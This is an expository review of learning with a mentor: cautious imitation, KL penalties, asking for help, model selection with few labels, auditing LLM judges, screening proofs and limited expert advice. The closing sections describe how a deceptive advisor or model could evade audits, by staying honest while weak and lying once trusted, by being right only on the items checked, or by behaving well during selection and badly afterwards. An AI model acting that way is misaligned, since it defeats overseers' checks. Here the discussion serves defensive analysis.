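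With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client quit. Three eighths of the steps involved a request, so it asked a question on roughly 4% of requests. In one run, it was still cautious after 1,000 steps. For one combination of features, the leading models' probabilities ranged from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used 11%, although the most likely model's figure was 22%.

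The experiment satisfies the main assumption by design, because the simulated agent is one of the 530,000 models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic for a real mentor. They suggest a close approximation might be enough if it rarely predicts the dangerous events, but they don't prove it. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires estimating the true model's starting weight, and they have no general method for doing that.

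### Why averaging the models is risky

Cautious imitation also matters when the imitator is used to limit another system. Developers often train a language model to earn high reward while penalizing it for departing from a "base" model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this limit can fail if the base model averages over candidate models.

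The usual penalty, KL divergence, is $\ln(1/p)$ for a system that always takes an action to which the base model gives probability $p$. In the example with three models, the average gives surgery a probability of 2%, so a system that always operates on such a patient incurs a penalty of only $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. A large enough reward for operating would outweigh this penalty. Under the lowest-probability rule, surgery has zero probability, so the penalty is infinite.

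More data about the mentor doesn't necessarily help. Two models that have made the same predictions in every past situation keep the same relative weights, however long the record, and can still make completely different predictions in a new one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty for behaving badly after a new kind of event depends on how simple the event and the bad behaviour are to describe, and doesn't otherwise grow with the amount of training data. Simple new events keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found with road conditions.

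They recommend the cautious imitator as the base model and summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". But the cautious imitator, like exact Bayesian averaging, takes too much computation to run on realistic sets of models, so they could not test it.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the possibility of ruin into the measure of success. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. If $\mu_t$ is this probability in round $t$, the chance of getting through the whole run is the product

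$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T.$$

Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run without an irreversible mistake, minus the decision-maker's. Average regret per round is not a useful measure here, because even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per decision leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 decisions. The aim is for both total regret and the share of decisions that need the mentor to approach zero as runs get longer.

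The decision-maker never sees the payoffs, since a safe outcome doesn't reveal how close it came to disaster, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization" so that it can apply those answers to new situations. Under this assumption, taking in situation $x$ the action that the mentor would take in situation $x'$ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. For example, an action the mentor chose for one patient is nearly safe for a very similar patient.

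This assumption isn't enough on its own. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, $L = 1$, and the 10,000 situations are spread evenly over this range. An opponent divides the range into 1,000 equal sections and flips a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The risk of the wrong action rises from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 2,000 in the middle, and averages 1 in 4,000. Neighbouring sections can therefore have opposite safe actions without breaking the assumption.

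With 500 questions, the decision-maker can ask about at most half of the sections. It has to guess on the roughly 5,000 decisions in the rest, and gets about 2,500 of them wrong. The risks from these mistakes add up to 0.625, so its chance of survival is about $e^{-0.625}$, or 54%, while the mentor would survive for certain. With a million decisions, 5,000 questions and 10,000 sections, the chance falls to 0.2%. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of decisions on which the decision-maker asks the mentor tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1, which means that in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided.

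### Asking about unfamiliar situations

The opponent's construction requires the mentor's behaviour to be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor follows some rule from a known set, and that the set is simple enough that a learner could learn the rule if mistakes were harmless. One measure of this simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when some rule in the set is always right. For a set of 16 rules, the halving bound limits it to at most four.

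An infinite set can also have a low dimension. If the mentor says "yes" in exactly one situation out of infinitely many, a learner can keep answering "no" and make just one mistake, so the dimension is 1. A decision-maker who acts only when all remaining rules agree might have to ask in every round. (If an opponent can't choose situations exactly, only a distribution that isn't too concentrated, a finite VC dimension is enough.)

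The method combines exponential weights with a test of familiarity:

1. The decision-maker draws a rule from the set in proportion to weight and notes which action it recommends.
2. Among earlier situations in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor chose this same action, it finds the one closest to the current situation.
3. If even that one is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the decision-maker asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it.
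4. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

The decision-maker also asks the mentor at random in a small share of rounds and uses those answers to update the weights, which limits the number of mistakes. The familiarity test limits the harm from each mistake. If the decision-maker takes a wrong action, the mentor has chosen that same action in a situation at most $\varepsilon$ away, so the mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. If the expected number of mistakes is at most $M$, total regret is at most $L\varepsilon M$.

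In a follow-up, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show that other learning methods can take the place of exponential weights. With $k$ random questions on average and a Littlestone dimension of $d$, the number of mistakes is at most $dT/k$. They set

$$k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}, \qquad \varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The table shows what their proof gives for one dimension, situations between 0 and 1, two actions, $L = 1$ and $d = 4$.

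| Decisions | Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Share of decisions with a question | Mistakes | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 12% | 40 | 40% |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 3.4% | 126 | 13% |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 400 | 4% |

(All the figures except the threshold are upper limits on the average.)

Longer runs contain more mistakes, but the harm from each mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. Within a single run, total regret never falls if the mentor is always safe. Longer runs have lower total regret than shorter ones because the decision-maker knows the length in advance and sets a stricter threshold from the start. The stricter threshold requires more questions, but the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

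For a set of only 16 rules, acting when the rules agree is far better than the familiarity test, because it takes at most 15 questions and makes no mistakes. The familiarity test is useful when the set is so large that its rules rarely agree. The test gets much less efficient with more dimensions, because the recorded answers must cover the space. With ten dimensions, both the added risk and the share of questions shrink as $T^{-1/22}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions. The random questions alone then take up 66% of 10,000 decisions and 43% of 100 million.

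### What counts as familiar

The limit on the harm from a mistake depends on how the distance between cases is measured. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. Spots this similar in size usually carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would rate two very different cases as close. They reply that a better description of the cases would put them far apart, and that the decision-maker only has to detect when a case is unfamiliar, not construct that description.

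That is still a strong requirement. The proof assumes that the decision-maker measures distances perfectly, and the paper acknowledges that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem. If the detector wrongly treats a case as familiar, the risk of catastrophe from a mistake on that case can be anything up to certainty. A malicious party would have reason to disguise dangerous cases as routine ones, so a detector that works well on ordinary data may not be good enough.

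### When actions have lasting consequences

In the model so far, the decision-maker's mistakes don't affect the situations in which the mentor's choices are compared. But an action often determines what happens next. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, the decision-maker can only guess, and it can't make up for a wrong guess however skilled it later becomes.

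Some definitions of regret obscure this problem because they evaluate the decision-maker's actions only in the situations it reaches. Once it is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so it appears to make no further mistakes. The 2025 paper instead compares the decision-maker's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Under this definition, regret is nearly $T$ if the decision-maker chooses Hell when the mentor would have chosen Heaven.

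The same method works here without changes. Plaut and colleagues define the catastrophe as a departure from the course events would have taken under the mentor. If the total probability of such a departure is at most $R$, and each round's reward is between 0 and 1, the departures lower the expected total reward by at most about $RT$. Each mistake can also directly lower it by at most 1. In the last row of the table, these two limits add up to about 4% of the largest possible reward over 100 million decisions.

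This guarantee requires that when the decision-maker copies the mentor's action from one situation to a similar one, the two situations lead to similar futures. With this assumption, it covers environments with infinitely many situations and no way to start again. Earlier guarantees of this kind needed a finite number of situations, so that the decision-maker could eventually ask about each one. The algorithm isn't yet practical, partly because it has to build and store a large set of rules that approximates all the possible ones.

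### When the mentor is wrong or unavailable

At best, these methods are about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the run, a decision-maker with zero regret has the same 5% chance. Acting on agreement is especially sensitive to the mentor's wrong answers, because a single one removes the perfect advisor from the list, and the remaining advisors may then agree on something dangerous. If the mentor is wrong once in 1,000 answers, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 15 is about 1.5%.

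The mentor also has to be available throughout the run. With one perfect advisor and 15 others, the decision-maker has to ask the mentor at most 15 questions, but the last disagreement may come on the 10,000th decision, and the decision-maker can't act safely until the mentor answers. Asking so few questions therefore saves less of the mentor's time than one might expect, unless the decision can wait.

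*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers a decision-maker who has no mentor but can always do nothing, for a reward of 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The decision-maker knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation, and that the reward for acting changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that situation.

Standard bandit methods begin by trying every option, which can be disastrous here. Liaw and Plaut show that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, acting in the first round regardless of how unfamiliar the situation is can have an infinite expected loss. But too much caution can also be harmful. Suppose $L = 1$ and all 10,000 situations are at a distance of 10,000 from the familiar one. Acting might always earn 1 or always lose 9,999. Trying once loses 9,999 in the bad case, while never trying gives up 10,000 in the good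 case.

The method acts only within a distance of about $\ln T$ from the familiar situation. It divides this region into small cells, tries acting in each and stops in a cell once the results show that acting there is harmful. If situations come independently from a fixed distribution, average regret tends to zero. For $T = 10{,}000$ decisions and $L = 1$, the distance limit is about 9.2, so a single attempt can still lose roughly nine times the largest possible gain. The method suits a decision-maker who can tolerate losses of that size and can safely do nothing whenever the method doesn't act. It doesn't suit a car in fast traffic, where doing nothing is unsafe.

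## Choosing among AI models and judges with few human labels

Someone who wants to sort wildlife photographs can now download a trained model instead of training one. The Hugging Face repository alone had more than 1.9 million trained models in 2025, so the harder task is to find one that works well on these photographs. The models are the advisors here, and a human label on a photograph is a check. A wrong choice is usually easy to reverse, so the aim is to find a good model with as few checks as possible.

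### Model Picker and CODA

*Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (Karimi, Gürel and colleagues, 2020) adapted exponential weights to this task. Its method, Model Picker, takes one item at a time and checks it with a probability that depends on how the models disagree. The probability is the largest value of $w(1-w)$ across the possible right answers, where $w$ is the share of the weight belonging to models that would be wrong if that answer were right. On yes/no questions, this value is a quarter of the $4x(1-x)$ in the rule of Castro and colleagues. The probability has a small minimum unless all the models agree, in which case it is zero.

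With 16 models and 10,000 items, Model Picker's expected regret is at most $2\sqrt{2T\ln N} \approx 471$. If the best model makes 400 mistakes, Model Picker makes at most about 1,633 checks on average, which is three times the budget in the running example. In tests on streams of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, it needed labels for about 13% of them to identify the best of 102 models with 90% confidence. The best competing method needed up to 2.6 times as many labels for the same confidence.

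Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, reduced the number of checks further with a method called CODA, which looks at the whole collection before choosing what to label:

1. CODA adds up the models' predicted probabilities for each item and takes the most likely answer as the consensus.
2. It compares each model with the consensus to form a starting belief about that model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true category.
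3. From these beliefs, it computes the probability that each model is the most accurate.
4. It picks the item whose label should tell it most about which model is best.
5. A person labels that item, and CODA updates the confusion matrices and returns to step 3.

Step 4 uses entropy, which is zero when one model is certainly the best and highest when all are equally likely to be. If $P$ is the current set of probabilities, $P^c$ is what they would become if the label turned out to be $c$, and $\pi(c\mid x)$ is the estimated chance of that label for item $x$, then CODA picks the item with the largest expected drop in entropy,

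$$H(P) - \sum_c \pi(c\mid x)\,H(P^c).$$

The confusion matrices let one label inform estimates for many items. If a label shows that a model classified a fox as a dog, CODA lowers its estimate of that model's accuracy on all foxes.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks, including spotting tumours and toxic comments, with between 9 and 240 models per task. In more than half of the tests, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best. They report that it reduced the number of labels needed by upwards of 70% compared with the previous best method. To compare methods, they added up the gap in accuracy between the chosen model and the best one after each of the first 100 labels. CODA had the lowest total on 18 of the 26 tasks.

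On four tasks, CODA did worse than labelling items at random. It did worst on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where its total was six times as high. Kay and colleagues attribute this failure, and a similar one on toxic comments, to unequal categories combined with biased models. The best model for toxic comments was right on 98% of the common category but only 54% of the rare one. CODA underrated this model because it at first overestimated how common the rare category was. On CoLA, after about 70 labels, CODA chose a model that gave the same answer to every item.

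### When the models share an error

The consensus is a poor starting point if most of the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that 12 of 16 models are wrong on the same 20% of yes/no questions and the other four are always right. The consensus matches the 12 on every question and the four on only 80% of them. Before checking any answers, CODA therefore ranks the 12 less accurate models above the four accurate ones.

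A few checks can correct this, because CODA's default settings give the consensus little weight. If a model agrees with the consensus at a rate $a$, CODA starts as if it had seen

$$\frac{1+0.1a}{0.5}$$

right answers from that model in each category, out of a total of 4.2. This is 2.20 for the twelve and 2.16 for the four. Each check on a disputed question adds 0.01 to the four models' right answers and 0.01 to the twelve models' wrong ones. Four checks per category, or eight in total, cancel the twelve models' lead, and the ninth reverses it. (This assumes that CODA first converts agreement counts to rates. The printed formula uses raw counts, which would outweigh any realistic number of checks in a large collection.)

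Neither method is likely to catch an error that all 16 models share. Model Picker never checks unanimous answers, and CODA is unlikely to, because such a check changes its estimates of all the models in much the same way. As with other advisors, finding such errors requires separately checking some answers chosen at random.

### Auditing an automated judge

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, because human raters are expensive. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, start from the verdicts of one such judge and use a small number of human checks to predict which verdicts people would disagree with. They describe each comparison by the difference between a reward model's internal representations of the two answers. (A reward model is a model trained to predict human preferences.) AURA then repeats four steps:

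1. It trains a small network to predict whether a person would agree with each verdict.
2. It adjusts these predictions using similar comparisons and verdicts that people have already checked.
3. It spreads evidence from verdicts it considers reliable, or that people have rejected, to similar uncertain ones, with a limit on the total change.
4. It sends people the verdicts that are most uncertain, most likely to affect the network and least like those already checked.

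When the estimates stop changing, AURA reverses every verdict that a person would probably disagree with. The table shows how often the verdicts matched human preferences on coding questions, before and after correction.

| Judge | Comparisons | Human checks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2,949 | 101 | 63.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2,971 | 102 | 63.2% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,820 | 97 | 63.6% | 67.2% |
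| Qwen2.5 7B | 8,884 | 279 | 53.7% | 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 8,240 | 262 | 50.3% | 72.9% |

Results on mathematical and factual questions were similar. The three stronger judges gained 2.4 to 3.6 percentage points, and the two weaker ones gained 21 to 24. Surprisingly, correction made the small Qwen model more accurate than GPT-5.4, though the two judged different sets of comparisons. The reward model's representations alone don't explain this, because a standard classifier that used them with 1,777 checks reached only 59.2% for Qwen.

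Spreading the evidence seems to matter much more than choosing which verdicts to check. On coding questions with Gemini as the judge, removing the spreading step (step 3) lowered the corrected accuracy from 66.9% to 53.4%, well below the uncorrected judge's accuracy. Checking random verdicts instead of chosen ones reduced the gain only from 3.3 points to 2.8. Repeated runs of the full method on this task differed by up to 2.8 points, so this half-point difference is weak evidence that choosing the checks helps. When Zhang and colleagues left the network untrained, random checks did better than chosen ones.

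AURA relies on the judge being about equally reliable on similar comparisons. Its correction made the judge less accurate in simulations where reliable and unreliable verdicts overlapped heavily and many numbers described each comparison.

### Screening proofs before experts read them

AI systems can now write mathematical proofs faster than experts can read them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use language models to screen proofs before experts read them. Valid proofs of hard problems are rare, and rejecting one may lose a discovery, whereas passing an invalid proof only takes up some reading time. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because if only 5% of the proofs are valid, a screen that rejects everything is 95% accurate. Nie and colleagues instead cap the share of valid proofs that the screen rejects, and then try to reject as many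 invalid ones as possible.

If a share $p$ of the proofs is valid, and the screen rejects a share $r$ of the invalid proofs and a share $f$ of the valid ones, an expert reads on average

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p(1-f)}$$

proofs for every valid one that gets through. With $p$ and $f$ both at 5%, this is 13.3 if the screen rejects 38.4% of invalid proofs and 6.9 if it rejects 70.4%.

These two rejection rates come from a test on Putnam competition problems. The lower one is for a model that judged each whole proof 16 times and rejected it if enough votes went against it. Using more votes didn't help, because repeating a judgement doesn't remove the judge's blind spots. The higher rate is for the paper's method, OSVerify, which separates finding possible errors from confirming them. A proposer looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter. A validator sees the whole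 proof but considers one proposed error at a time, voting 16 times on whether it is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if any one error gets enough votes as serious.

The validator has to be strict because each false alarm is another chance to reject a valid proof. If a valid proof attracts seven false alarms and the validator has an independent 1% chance of confirming each one, it rejects the proof 6.8% of the time, which is above a 5% cap.

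The next table shows the share of invalid proofs rejected when the screen may reject at most 5% of valid ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model chosen to simulate the case where problems are beyond a model's ability. The last column is for a validator trained to tell serious errors from minor or imaginary ones.

| Proofs | Valid | Invalid | Repeated votes | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
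|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 50 | 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 37 | 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof (research problems) | 35 | 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Experts would have to read 46% fewer invalid proofs on average with the untrained validator than with repeated votes, and 57% fewer with the trained one. On Hard2Verify, training couldn't help much, because the untrained validator already rejected nearly every invalid proof in which the proposer had found a real error.

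The main limitation is that Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds in the table using the same proofs they tested. In a more realistic trial, they set the threshold with 100 other valid Putnam proofs, aiming for 90% confidence that the screen would reject at most 5% of valid proofs. The screen then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and two of the 50 valid ones. This is encouraging, but with only 50 valid proofs, the true rate of rejecting valid proofs could be as high as about 12%.

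With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after corrections. OSVerify also checked proofs for an AI system that proved three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and other fields.

### When advice costs money too

In the running example, each check grades all 16 advisors at once, so it makes sense to consult them all. But that takes 160,000 consultations over the whole run, which may be too many if the advisors are doctors, financial advisers or large AI models. A limit on consultations requires a different method from a limit on checks.

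Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, assume that the decision-maker learns every outcome but can consult only $M$ of the $N$ advisors on each question. The decision-maker draws one advisor in proportion to weight and follows its advice, then consults $M-1$ others at random to see how they would have done. If $q$ is an advisor's share of the weight, the probability of consulting that advisor is

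$$q + (1-q)\frac{M-1}{N-1}.$$

As with random checks, the decision-maker divides each observed loss by this probability before updating the weights. These larger estimates multiply the price of overreacting to mistakes by at most $N/M$, which leads to a regret bound of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{N}{M}\,T\ln N}.$$

| Advisors consulted per question | Total consultations | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 160,000 | 333 |
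| 4 | 40,000 | 666 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 942 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,332 |

(The bound for 16 advisors is higher than the earlier 118 because the proof is simpler and doesn't assume that the decision-maker knows the length of the run.)

If checks are scarce as well, most of the consultations are unnecessary. With random checks, the weights change only after a check, so the decision-maker can consult one advisor on each of the 9,500 unchecked questions and all 16 on the 500 checked ones. This reduces the number of consultations from 160,000 to 17,500 without changing the regret bound of 527.

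The saving helps a malicious advisor, because being consulted is now evidence that its answer will be checked. A check accompanies 84% of consultations for an advisor with 1% of the weight, but fewer than 6% for one with 90% of the weight. A malicious advisor can therefore tell the truth while it has little influence and lie once it has a lot. Consulting some advisors at random on unchecked questions would weaken this evidence but use up part of the saving.

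### Spending most on the close contenders

Consulting all the advisors equally often is wasteful if some are clearly worse than others. Saad and Blanchard (2021), in *Fast rates for prediction with limited expert advice*, drop an advisor once another has proved better with high confidence, and spend the remaining consultations on the rest. They assume that the questions are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the loss is strongly convex, as squared error is. The number of consultations needed to drop an advisor is roughly proportional to the larger of

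$$\left(\frac{Ld}{\Delta}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{B}{\Delta}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far the advisor's average loss exceeds the best advisor's, and $d$ is the typical distance between their predictions. $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss, and $B$ bounds its range. Two advisors who usually make similar predictions are easier to compare because most of the luck affects both equally.

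Suppose 16 advisors predict probabilities and the decision-maker scores them by squared error, for which $L = 2$ and $B = 16$. Two advisors trail the best by 0.02 and the other 13 trail by 0.2, and each differs from the best by a typical distance of 0.5. Leaving out constants and logarithms, dropping each of the 13 takes 80 consultations, while the top three advisors need 2,500 each. The total is 8,540 consultations, 88% of them with the top three. Consulting everyone until the end would take 40,000. The constant in the theorem is 578, so these figures show only how the consultations divide among the advisors.

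The decision-maker doesn't have to settle every close contest. When the budget runs out, the method picks one surviving advisor, finds the survivor whose predictions differ from it most, and averages the two. For predictions $a$ and $b$ and outcome $y$,

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-y\right)^2 = \frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

Averaging the two predictions reduces the loss considerably when they are far apart, but the choice between them matters little when they are close.

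With two consultations per question, the excess loss on a new question shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ questions, apart from logarithms. Saad and Blanchard prove that with only one consultation per question, or only one advisor for the final prediction, no method can guarantee better than $1/\sqrt T$ with high probability. But the $1/T$ bound also grows with the square of the number of advisors, so for 16 advisors it is the better bound only after about 70,000 questions, ignoring constants.

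### Honest error and deliberate deception

The experiments with Model Picker, CODA, AURA and OSVerify all involved honest errors, not advisors trying to deceive. The classifiers had ordinary weaknesses, the judges had biases, and the invalid proofs contained mistakes. AURA's simulated errors were random, sometimes more frequent on hard cases, but never designed to defeat the audit.

The regret bounds for Model Picker and for the method of Seldin and colleagues cover hostile advice if the opponent fixes all of it in advance. Karimi and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because each stream was a random sample from a test set. Even for the sensor data, which had drifted since the models were trained, the test items all came from the same final batch.

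CODA has no such guarantee. It always picks the item whose label is expected to reduce entropy the most, so a developer who knows the other models' predictions and the right answers could work out which items it will choose and submit a model that is right on those items and wrong elsewhere. OSVerify could miss an error hidden in a part of the proof that the proposer tends not to check, because the validator considers only the errors it receives.

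CODA and the method of Saad and Blanchard also finish checking before anyone relies on the chosen advisors. A model that answers well during selection and badly afterwards would pass, no matter how many labels the decision-maker collected. Detecting this would require further checks while the model is in use.
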